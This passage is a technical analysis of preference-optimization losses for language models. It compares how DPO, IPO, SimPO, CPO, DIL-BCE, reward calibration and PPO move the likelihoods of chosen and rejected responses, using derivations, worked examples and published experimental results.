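Write $\log\pi_w$ and $\log\pi_l$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ for their lengths in tokens. The losses below use three versions of the margin:

$$m = \log\pi_w - \log\pi_l, \qquad \tilde m = m - m_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \bar m = \frac{\log\pi_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_l}{|y_l|}$$

The plain margin is $m$, its gain over the reference model is $\tilde m$, and $\bar m$ compares averages per token. For one pair, the losses are

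$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\tilde m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\ \delta - m) - \lambda \log\pi_w$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \max(0,\ -\bar m) - \lambda \log\pi_w$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\bar m - \gamma)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\, m) - \lambda \log\pi_w$$

The other Greek letters are positive constants that the developer chooses. IPO (identity preference optimization) penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target value. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and RRHF (a method that ranks responses) use a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin passes a threshold. SimPO (simple preference optimization) resembles DPO but normalises log-probabilities by length and uses no reference model. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) also uses no reference model. Like SLiC and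 RRHF, it adds ordinary training on the chosen response.

Differentiating each loss with respect to the two log-probabilities gives the update weights. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in its subscript holds and zero otherwise.

| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ | $1$ |
| IPO | $\frac{1}{\tau} - 2\tilde m$ | $\frac{1}{\tau} - 2\tilde m$ | $1$ |
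| SLiC | $\mathbf{1}_{m<\delta} + \lambda$ | $\mathbf{1}_{m<\delta}$ | $1+\lambda$ below the threshold |
| RRHF | $\frac{1}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\mathbf{1}_{\bar m<0} + \lambda$ | $\frac{1}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\mathbf{1}_{\bar m<0}$ | $\frac{\lvert y_l\rvert}{\lvert y_w\rvert} + \lambda\lvert y_l\rvert$ below the threshold |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\sigma(\gamma-\beta\bar m)$ | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\sigma(\gamma-\beta\bar m)$ | $\frac{\lvert y_l\rvert}{\lvert y_w\rvert}$ |
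| CPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)+\lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta\sigma(-\beta m)}$ |

Chen and colleagues give a similar table but write RRHF without length normalisation, which makes its ratio the same as SLiC's. The version here follows *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* by Yuan and colleagues.

### Targets and thresholds

DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, whereas IPO's weight reaches zero when the margin exceeds the reference model's by $1/(2\tau)$. If the margin grows past that point, IPO's weight turns negative and training narrows the margin again.

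As with DPO, the margin doesn't determine the log-probability of each response. With $\tau = 0.01$, IPO's target is a 50-nat gain in the margin, and training would still meet this target exactly if the chosen response's log-probability fell by 50 nats and the rejected one's by 100.

For a single pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC without its extra term all push the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, and the loss sets only the size of the push. With small enough steps of plain gradient descent, the three losses take the model along the same path and differ only in speed and in where they stop. If the chosen response loses probability on the way to a given margin under DPO, it loses the same amount on the way to that margin under IPO. A modest target margin can still help by stopping the model earlier on that path. With many pairs, the paths differ because each loss weights the pairs differently.

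The hinge losses stop more abruptly. SLiC pushes the rejected response down at full strength until the margin reaches $\delta$, then stops. RRHF's threshold is zero, so if the chosen response already has the higher average log-probability, RRHF has no negative gradient for that pair and reduces to supervised fine-tuning.

### A worked example

The ratio of the weights decides which way each response moves. Suppose that the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and that the gradient inner product is 5. Leaving out the step size, the general update formula for a pair gives

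$$\Delta\log\pi_w = 4d_w - 5d_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l = 5d_w - 9d_l$$

With $d_l$ fixed at 1, the results are:

| Ratio $d_w/d_l$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

With these gradients, equal weights, as in DPO and IPO, produce likelihood displacement. A ratio $d_w/d_l$ of 1.5 raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while a ratio of 2 raises both. The chosen response's likelihood doesn't fall if $4d_w \ge 5d_l$, a ratio of at least 1.25. The rejected response's likelihood doesn't rise if $5d_w \le 9d_l$, a ratio of at most 1.8. The range from 1.25 to 1.8 is the disentanglement band of Chen and colleagues.

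The band's upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times its lower edge, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the gradients, so its relative width depends only on the angle between them. Here $\rho$ is 0.83 and the edges differ by a factor of 1.44. At a similarity of 0.5 they would differ by a factor of 4, and at 0.95 by about 11%.

The relative size of the gradients determines where the band lies. Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 1.5 in the example, is the safest choice because it is the same proportional distance from both edges of the band. This margin matters because the ratio and the band both fluctuate from batch to batch.

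The last row of the table shows a less familiar failure, in which the margin itself shrinks. This happens above a ratio of 4, because the term for the chosen response raises the rejected response's log-probability more than the chosen one's. To first order, this can't happen when a loss weights the two responses equally, but it can when the term for the chosen response is strong, the two gradients overlap, and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

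### What length normalisation does to the ratio

SimPO's ratio is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. If the rejected response in the example had 300 tokens and the chosen one 200, the ratio would be 1.5, exactly in the middle of the band. If the lengths were equal, the ratio would be the same as DPO's, and both responses would become less likely. If the rejected response had 200 tokens and the chosen one 300, the ratio would be 0.67, and the chosen response would lose 2.3 instead of 1.

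Dividing by length is a rough substitute for dividing by the size of the gradient. If the gradients of a response's tokens pointed the same way, the size of their sum would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, and SimPO's correction would be about right. If the token gradients were unrelated, the size of their sum would grow only with the square root of the length, and SimPO would overcorrect. Dividing by length also doesn't correct for other reasons the rejected response might have the larger gradient, such as containing many improbable tokens.

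Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude that SimPO should help most when one response in the pair is much longer than the other. The effect of length depends on where it enters the formula. R-DPO, a variant of DPO that discourages long answers, adds the difference in length to the margin inside the loss, which changes how quickly the push fades but leaves the two weights equal.

### How strong the extra term is

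Adding $-\lambda\log\pi_w$ to a loss increases $d_w$ by $\lambda$ and does not change $d_l$. Razin and colleagues show that, for a single pair, this adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes. This term is never negative, so to first order, a large enough $\lambda$ always makes the chosen response more likely.

The same $\lambda$ can have a weak effect in one loss and dominate another. SLiC with $\lambda = 1$ has a ratio of 2 while the margin is below its threshold. CPO with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ has a ratio of 21 when the margin is zero, and the ratio grows as the margin widens. At ratios far above the band, CPO behaves much like supervised fine-tuning with a weak preference term. An implementation that averages the extra term over the response's tokens would have a much smaller ratio.

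This helps explain why the best SFT coefficients in Razin and colleagues' experiments differed so much between DPO and IPO. They tuned the coefficient to get the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best value was 0.1 with DPO and 1,000 with IPO. Smaller values had no noticeable effect with IPO, which they attribute to the larger scale of its loss. At the start of training, the preference loss puts a weight of 0.05 on each response in their version of DPO and 100 in their version of IPO. If the SFT term uses the summed log-probability, as in their formula, the ratio of the total weight on the preferred response to the weight on the dispreferred one starts at 3 for DPO and 11 for IPO, so the ratios are much closer than the coefficients.

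Another variant, DPOP, targets likelihood displacement directly. It boosts the chosen response only while the model assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does.

Whether a high ratio is a problem depends on the purpose of training. If the chosen responses come from a stronger model or from human demonstrations, the developer usually wants them to become more likely and may accept the rejected ones becoming more likely too. In safety training, that increase in the rejected responses would be a failure. The extra term is also appropriate only if the chosen responses are worth imitating, which a preference label doesn't establish.

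### Training curves on summarisation

Yuan and colleagues compared the losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one pass over the data, using low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They tracked the log-probabilities of held-out summaries.

| Loss | Chosen response on average | Rejected response on average |
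|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | Falls | Falls further |
| IPO, SimPO (per token) | Falls | Falls further |
| CPO, RRHF, SLiC, DPOP | Rises | Depends on the loss and the stage of training |
| SPPO | Rises | Falls |

SPPO belongs to a different family, which scores the two responses separately. The other results are consistent with the update weights. Losses with equal weights lowered the likelihood of both responses, and every loss with an extra push on the chosen response raised that response's likelihood. In at least one run, both responses became more likely, especially towards the end of training.

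Even where their long-run trends differed, the two curves tended to rise and fall together from step to step. Overlapping gradients should produce this pattern. The chosen and rejected responses are both short summaries of the same posts, so a batch that raises the likelihood of the chosen ones also tends to raise the likelihood of the rejected ones.

The curves for IPO and SimPO show averages per token, while the others show values for whole responses. Each response has a fixed length, so the two measures move in the same direction for any single response. But the sizes of the falls aren't comparable across the two kinds of plot, and long responses have more influence on an average over many responses when it uses whole-response values.

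The IPO run probably also differed from the formula above, because the TRL library, which Yuan and colleagues used, averages log-probabilities by length in its version of IPO. That gives IPO the same weight ratio as SimPO. The curve is therefore evidence about length-normalised IPO, and doesn't show how far the original loss would have lowered the likelihood of the chosen summaries.

The team also skipped the usual SFT stage on this dataset. Part of the rise under CPO, RRHF and SLiC may come from the model learning what a TL;DR summary looks like, which SFT would normally have taught it beforehand. Learning this would raise the likelihood of the rejected summaries too.

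### Measuring the ratio during training

Chen and colleagues trained four models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters, mainly on UltraFeedback, and recorded whether each loss kept its weight ratio inside the band.

On Pythia-410M, the smallest model, the ratio for DPO and IPO repeatedly fell below the lower edge of the band, and both responses lost probability. The ratio for CPO often reached or crossed the upper edge, and both responses gained probability. SimPO's ratio stayed closer to the band but sometimes drifted towards its edges, with mixed results. The failures were more pronounced on Pythia-2.8B, where SimPO, like DPO and IPO, lowered the probability of the chosen response over long stretches. DPO on Qwen2.5-7B showed a milder form of the same pattern, with a gradual decline.

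CPO is the most informative case because its weights often fell outside the band that would work, even though that band was wide. The band was wide because CPO's two gradients had a low cosine similarity. Distinct responses therefore don't guarantee good behaviour if the loss weights them badly. This complements the earlier finding that very similar responses cause the worst displacement under DPO, since similarity narrows the band.

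The measurements also give reason to doubt that length normalisation is a general remedy. SimPO's correction depends only on the lengths of the two responses, so it stays constant while the ratio needed to separate the responses changes as the model learns.

### IPO on one-token answers

Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiment with IPO instead of DPO. The table again gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

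| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

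IPO appears to cause smaller drops than DPO in most rows, but it used a tenth of DPO's learning rate because higher rates made its training unstable. The IPO models therefore changed less over the same 100 steps. In Gemma-2B, the largest drop in the probability of "Yes" was 0.01. This is too small to mean much, because the measure takes the largest drop at any point in training and so includes small fluctuations.

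The OLMo figures for "Yes" over "No" also match, to two decimals, the figures for DPO without an SFT stage in another of the paper's tables. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The clearest result comes from training OLMo-1B with IPO to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained probability included "Yes" and "Sure", which mean the opposite. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", some of the probability went to "Maybe" and "Perhaps". So even catastrophic displacement can occur with a finite target margin.

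The size of the target helps to explain why. These runs used $\tau = 0.01$, which sets a target gain of 50 nats. A chosen token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 nats, so nearly all of the gain has to come from lowering the rejected token's probability. The target was so large that IPO did little to limit this drop before the damage occurred.

### Losses that score each response separately

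Apart from their extra terms, the losses so far depend on a difference between the two responses. Another group scores each response separately, usually based on the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be this ratio for the chosen and the rejected response. Both equal 1 at the start of training.

The simplest example to interpret comes from DIL, a family of losses derived from imitation learning. Its DIL-BCE version treats the problem as classification:

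$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIL-BCE}} = \log\Big(1+\frac{1}{r_w}\Big) + \log(1+r_l)$$

This loss trains a classifier with logit $\log r$ to label chosen responses 1 and rejected responses 0. The second term is half the NPO loss from unlearning with $\beta = 1$, so DIL-BCE combines NPO unlearning of the rejected response with a matching term that pushes up the likelihood of the chosen one.

| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ |
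|---|---|---|
| DIL-BCE | $\frac{1}{1+r_w}$ | $\frac{r_l}{1+r_l}$ |
| DIL-UKL | $1$ | $r_l$ |
| DIL-LSIF | $r_w$ | $r_l^2$ |
| DDRO | $1$ | $\frac{r_l}{2-r_l}$ |
| KTO | $\lambda_w\,\frac{r_w}{(1+r_w)^2}$ | $\lambda_l\,\frac{r_l}{(1+r_l)^2}$ |
| SPPO | $\beta^{-1}-\log\pi_w$ | $\beta^{-1}+\log\pi_l$ |

DIL-UKL, DIL-LSIF and DDRO (direct density ratio optimization) come from different methods for estimating the ratio of two probability distributions. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) was designed for separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need pairs. The table simplifies KTO and SPPO (self-play preference optimization) and omits a common factor of 2 from SPPO.

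All of these losses have a negative gradient, and all are used here with fixed datasets. Yet in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the DIL losses often lowered the likelihood of the rejected response without lowering that of the chosen one. On Mistral-7B, DPO and DIL-BCE both widened the margin between the two responses, but the likelihood of the chosen response ended up much higher under DIL-BCE.

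The update weights suggest why. At the first step, DIL-BCE gives both responses a weight of one half, so it moves the model in the same direction as DPO. In the worked example, both responses start to become less likely. But each weight depends on the likelihood of its own response, so $d_l$ shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely, and $d_w$ grows as the chosen response does. If the gradients stay as they are, $d_w/d_l$ reaches 1.25 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 0.36 nats. By then the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by only about 0.05 nats, and it starts to recover.

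From then on, the ratio stays inside the band. At the lower edge, the log-probability of the chosen response stays constant while that of the rejected one falls, which reduces $d_l$ and raises the ratio. At the upper edge, the log-probability of the rejected response stays constant while that of the chosen one rises, which reduces $d_w$ and lowers the ratio. DPO doesn't adjust its ratio, which remains 1, and in the example the chosen response loses one nat for every four that the rejected one loses.

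This argument explains only a tendency, because in real training the gradients change and updates for one pair affect others. It fits the observation by Chen and colleagues that the responses often separate only after an early stage.

DIL-BCE and DIL-UKL spare the chosen response partly because they push the rejected one down less. DIL-BCE's downward weight shrinks quickly as the rejected response becomes less likely, and is about 0.00005 after a fall of 10 nats. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still pushes at 54% of its initial strength when the margin has grown by 10 nats. DIL-UKL is weaker still in the worked example, where the rejected response would settle at 56% of its original probability while the chosen one kept rising.

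KTO's behaviour is harder to predict because its ratio depends on the constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$. Its weights are also largest when a response is as likely as it was under the reference model, and they shrink as the response becomes more or less likely than that. If a chosen response has already lost much of its probability, its own term in the loss therefore does little to raise it.

SPPO's ratio is above 1 because log-probabilities are negative and $\beta^{-1}$ is a large constant. This makes it easier for the chosen response to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall. SPPO achieved both in the TL;DR runs. If the loss measures each response relative to a reference model, the ratio starts at 1 and grows as both responses lose probability, which corrects the imbalance much as DIL-BCE does.

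Scoring each response separately isn't enough by itself. With DDRO on Pythia-2.8B, the ratio was visibly outside the band, and the responses failed to separate. One possible reason is the denominator of DDRO's downward weight, $2 - r_l$. If updates for other pairs double the rejected response's probability, the denominator reaches zero and the weight becomes infinite. Doubling adds only 0.7 nats to the log-probability, which is a small change for a long response.

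DIL-BCE keeps the negative gradient and the off-policy data but often avoids the joint fall, so those two conditions can't be sufficient to cause likelihood displacement. Training on a difference does matter, seemingly because it fixes the ratio of the two update weights, usually at too low a value. The remaining question is whether changing the ratio alone, while keeping DPO's loss, also tends to avoid the joint fall.

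### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues tested this with a method called reward calibration. At each step, it estimates the sizes of the two gradients and computes the central ratio $r^\star = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. It then multiplies the chosen response's gradient by $\sqrt{r^\star/r}$, where $r$ is the loss's current ratio, and divides the rejected response's gradient by the same number. This changes the balance of the update but not the value of the loss.

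In the worked example, DPO has $r = 1$ and $r^\star = 1.5$. Calibration multiplies the upward push by 1.22 and the downward push by 0.82. If DPO's two weights are both 1 before calibration, the chosen response gains 0.8 and the rejected one loses 1.2. The responses therefore separate, but the margin grows by 2 instead of 3.

Computing full gradients for both responses would take a lot of compute, so the method uses only those of the output layer, or of the last trained adapter when most of the model is frozen. It also averages its estimates over recent steps, so the correction suits the typical pair better than any particular one. On Mistral-7B, the band estimated from the last layers closely matched the one estimated from all trained parameters, and calibration lengthened training from about 11 hours to 11.4.

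Calibration usually kept DPO's ratio inside the band for more of the training, and the likelihood of the chosen response held steady or rose slightly while that of the rejected one fell. This happened in models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, often after a short initial phase. With DIL-BCE, calibration made little difference on Qwen2.5-7B, where training was already fairly stable, but on Mistral-7B it visibly moved the ratio towards the middle of the band and steadied the likelihood of the chosen response. The effect on DPO is good evidence that the balance of the weights causes much of the fall in both likelihoods, since calibrated DPO still trains on a difference between the two responses and uses the same data.

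The balance doesn't explain everything. With calibrated CPO on Mistral-7B, the likelihoods of both responses fell together for short periods, although the ratio was mostly inside the band. Under the formula for a single pair, this can't happen while the ratio is inside the band. Either the ratio left the band during those periods, or the fall came from something the formula omits, such as updates for other pairs or AdamW's rescaling of gradients.

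### Effects on benchmarks

It is less clear that keeping the chosen response's probability high improves the model. The table gives average scores without and with calibration. The averages cover four tests of knowledge and reasoning for Pythia-2.8B, and those four plus two mathematics tests for the larger models.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
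| IPO | 26.70 → 28.98 | – | – |
| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B probably arose because the uncalibrated run failed. The baseline in the same paper, presumably the model before preference training, scored 36.13, and calibrated DPO beat it by only 0.3 points. Uncalibrated DPO scored 36.84 when trained for two epochs instead of one, which would be odd if displacement had ruined the model during the first epoch.

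On three of the six tests, the uncalibrated DPO run has exactly the same scores as the uncalibrated DDRO run, which solved none of the mathematics problems. Yet the DPO run solved as many grade-school problems as the healthy models did. An evaluation error would explain this better than likelihood displacement.

The results for Pythia-2.8B are more credible. DPO, IPO and SimPO, which had most clearly lowered the likelihood of the chosen response, gained between 1.9 and 2.3 points. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the standard errors on two of the four tests were mostly between 1.4 and 1.7 points. In a separate test of open-ended answers, judged by DeepSeek V3.2, calibrated DPO won 70.6% of comparisons against the baseline and calibrated DIL-BCE won 51.4%.

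But uncalibrated DDRO had the best average on Pythia-2.8B, even though its ratio was outside the band. Calibration moved the ratio towards the band but lowered DDRO's average by 1.35 points. CPO, which tended to raise the likelihood of both responses, came second among the uncalibrated losses. On these benchmarks, a model could do well without separating the two responses at all, and calibration helped most where the likelihood of the chosen response had been falling.

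## What changes when the model learns from its own samples, as in PPO

The preference losses compared so far train on fixed pairs, so comparing them can't show how much likelihood displacement comes from training on responses that the model didn't sample itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, also has a negative gradient, but applies it to responses that the policy has just sampled.

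### One round of PPO

RLHF with PPO starts from the same preference pairs as DPO but uses them only to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's own responses, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and its training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is DPO's loss with scores in place of log-probabilities. Scores don't have to add up to one, so lowering the rejected response's score does not move probability anywhere. The policy itself changes only in the next stage, which repeats four steps:

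1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The result is $R(y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Averaged over samples, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model.
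3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is the result it expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage $A(y)$. PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the baseline.
4. The policy takes one or more gradient steps on these samples, which the algorithm then discards.

In practice, PPO works token by token. It applies a KL penalty at every token but adds the reward model's score only at the last one, as Rafailov and colleagues explain in *From r to Q*.

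Without the refinements for reusing samples, the update follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

PPO pushes a sample's probability down when its advantage $A$ is negative. If three samples have rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the baseline is their average of 0.5, the update pushes the first two up and the third down. The average rises as the policy improves. Once it reaches 0.7, the update pushes down a response with a reward of 0.6, which it would have pushed up earlier. PPO can therefore penalise a response that people once chose over another, because the policy now usually does better.

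### Why the downward push fades

PPO penalises a response only when the policy samples it, so less likely responses are penalised less often. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method on which PPO builds, is stable on samples from the current policy and unstable on old ones.

For one-token answers with free logits, the argument takes one line. If the advantages average zero under the policy, the expected change in the logit of answer $i$ is

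$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i A_i$$

Now suppose that the answers come from a fixed dataset instead, in which answer $i$ has frequency $\mu_i$, and that the advantages average zero over that dataset. The change becomes

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\mu_i A_i$$

The update no longer includes the policy's own probability as a factor, so the logit of a bad answer in the dataset falls by the same amount at every step, however improbable the answer already is.

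For example, suppose a good answer has reward 1, a bad one has reward 0, and both start at a probability of 0.5. The table gives the approximate log-probability of the bad answer with a step size of 1. The fixed dataset contains both answers equally often, and DPO treats them as a preference pair with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Steps | REINFORCE on its own samples | REINFORCE on a fixed dataset | DPO on a fixed pair |
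|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 10 | −2.8 | −5 | −1.3 |
| 100 | −5.3 | −50 | −7.9 |
| 1,000 | −7.6 | −500 | −29 |

DPO lowers the rejected response's probability slowly at first, because $\beta$ multiplies its gradient, but it eventually lowers it far more than on-policy REINFORCE does. DPO's push on the rejected response weakens as the margin grows, but much more slowly than REINFORCE's. If the chosen response keeps its probability, DPO's push eventually shrinks in proportion to $\pi_l^{\,\beta}$, where $\pi_l$ is the rejected response's probability. On-policy, the push shrinks in proportion to $\pi_l$. To weaken the push tenfold, the rejected response's log-probability has to fall by 2.3 nats on-policy and by 23 nats under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

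Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) show in *3D-Properties* that DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, $\pi_l$, goes to infinity as $\pi_l$ approaches zero. Converting to the gradient with respect to the logit multiplies it by roughly $\pi_l$, and the result shrinks as $\pi_l^{\,\beta}$. DPO's push on the logit therefore fades too slowly, which is a milder fault than growing without limit.

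Their toy experiment still shows the effect over time. They trained a small network with DPO on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it as the probability of the rejected ones approached zero, while the two unseen responses became more likely. They report that these problems are milder when the response pairs are sampled from the policy, because the rejected responses start out more probable and take longer to approach zero.

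A policy almost never samples the same response of ordinary length twice, so the argument applies instead to tokens that recur in similar contexts and to recurring behaviours such as refusing or changing the subject. On-policy training penalises these as often as they appear, so the total penalty shrinks as they become rare.

In Sasaki and Sato's 100-pair DPO experiment, the rejected responses started at an average log-probability of about −259. A policy would sample a response like that with a probability of about $e^{-259}$, so PPO would in practice never penalise it directly. DPO, by contrast, penalised every rejected response on each pass, and their average log-probability fell by 76 nats in the first 100 passes.

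The push also fades for good responses. A good response that has become rare seldom appears among the samples, so training seldom pushes its probability back up. Le Roux and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of REINFORCE. Sampling also doesn't remove the overlap between gradients. Each bad sample still gets a full-strength push down, which can lower the probability of similar good responses, and researchers have measured such drops under GRPO, a relative of PPO.

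### What clipping adds

Generating text is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples are slightly off-policy. PPO tracks the drift with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio drops below 0.8, which is a fall of 0.22 nats in log-probability. With a positive advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio rises above 1.2.

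Clipping stops the repeated penalty that a fixed dataset allows, but only within a batch. The next batch is sampled from the updated policy, so the ratio starts again at 1 and the token's log-probability can fall by another 0.22 nats before clipping applies. Over the whole of training, the decline is limited because the token is sampled less often as its probability falls. Clipping limits how far the token's own penalty can lower its probability before a new batch reflects the change. However, it removes only that token's own gradient, so updates for other tokens can still push its probability below the threshold.

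By limiting how far the policy drifts, clipping also helps balance updates when an algorithm compares samples within a group. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the advantages in such a group sum to zero, which should balance the upward and downward pushes on the responses' probabilities. But each response's contribution to the loss also depends on its log-probability under the current policy. Sampling all responses from the same policy and limiting drift keep these log-probabilities comparable. Otherwise, either the upward or the downward pushes can dominate the update.

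Clipping does not remove PPO's need for fresh samples. Le Roux and colleagues ran PPO for a full pass over a fixed set of solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. PPO soon stopped improving the model because most of the data had moved outside the clipping range and no longer contributed a gradient.

### When a chosen response should lose probability

The KL penalty gives each response a probability at which training should stop changing it. If a response has lost 10 nats relative to the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty term adds 1 to its reward. As a response keeps losing probability, its total reward therefore rises until it is no longer below average.

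To find the exact level, maximise the expected result over all distributions $\pi$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must make no difference. This requires $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ to have the same value for every response. Dividing by $\beta$ and making the probabilities add up to one gives

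$$\log\pi^*(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The term $\log Z$ acts as a kind of average reward that gives more weight to high values. A response should gain probability if $r(y)/\beta$ is above $\log Z$ and lose probability if it is below, even if the response is better than a particular rejected one.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards divided by $\beta$ are 1, 0 and 2. Then $Z$ is 3.14 and $\log Z$ is 1.14.

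| Response | Reference probability | $r/\beta$ | Optimal probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.14 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 0.47 | +0.86 |

If a preference pair has the first response as chosen and the second as rejected, the margin between them widens by exactly 1 nat, but the chosen response loses probability to a better third response. This meets the definition of likelihood displacement, even though the policy is exactly the one that training should find.

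The example also illustrates the identity from *From r to Q*. The three changes in log-probability, weighted by the reference probabilities, average −0.24, which is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the new policy. Samples from the reference model therefore lose log-probability on average, as they do under any method.

Chosen responses differ from typical samples, though, because a judge picked each as the better of two. If a judge who always prefers the higher reward compares pairs of different responses drawn from this reference model, the log-probability of the chosen ones rises by 0.37 nats on average at the optimum. The average change can also be negative. If the best response is very rare under the reference model and has a very high reward, nearly all the pairs lack it, and nearly every chosen response should lose probability. A falling average is therefore hard to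 interpret without knowing where the probability went.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries, both with and without supervised fine-tuning first. After fine-tuning, the chosen responses lost log-probability relative to the reference model. Without it, their average showed little trend and stayed above its starting value. This fits the identity, but it can't show that the drops were as large as the optimum required.

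### Sampling exposes where the probability went

On-policy training can also correct harmful displacement. Suppose that penalising "Never" raises the probability of "Yes" when the better answer is "No", as happened in the one-token DPO experiments of Razin and colleagues. PPO would soon sample "Yes", the reward model would give it a low score, and the next update would lower its probability. DPO's loss uses only the two answers in the pair, so it doesn't penalise the rise in "Yes".

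Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a theorem that explains this difference by coverage, which is how well the reference model's samples represent the responses a trained policy might give. DPO can't guarantee a near-optimal policy unless the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is reasonably bounded for every possible policy $\pi$. Online RLHF only needs the ratio to be bounded for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. It measures that divergence on its own samples and can keep it small, whereas a policy trained with DPO on data with gaps can have an infinite divergence from the reference model.

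A partial remedy called HyPO trains on fixed pairs with DPO's loss but estimates the KL penalty from fresh samples, which don't need to be scored. On Reddit summaries, HyPO beat DPO in GPT-4's evaluations and stayed closer to the reference model. Some of the benefit of sampling therefore comes from the KL penalty alone.

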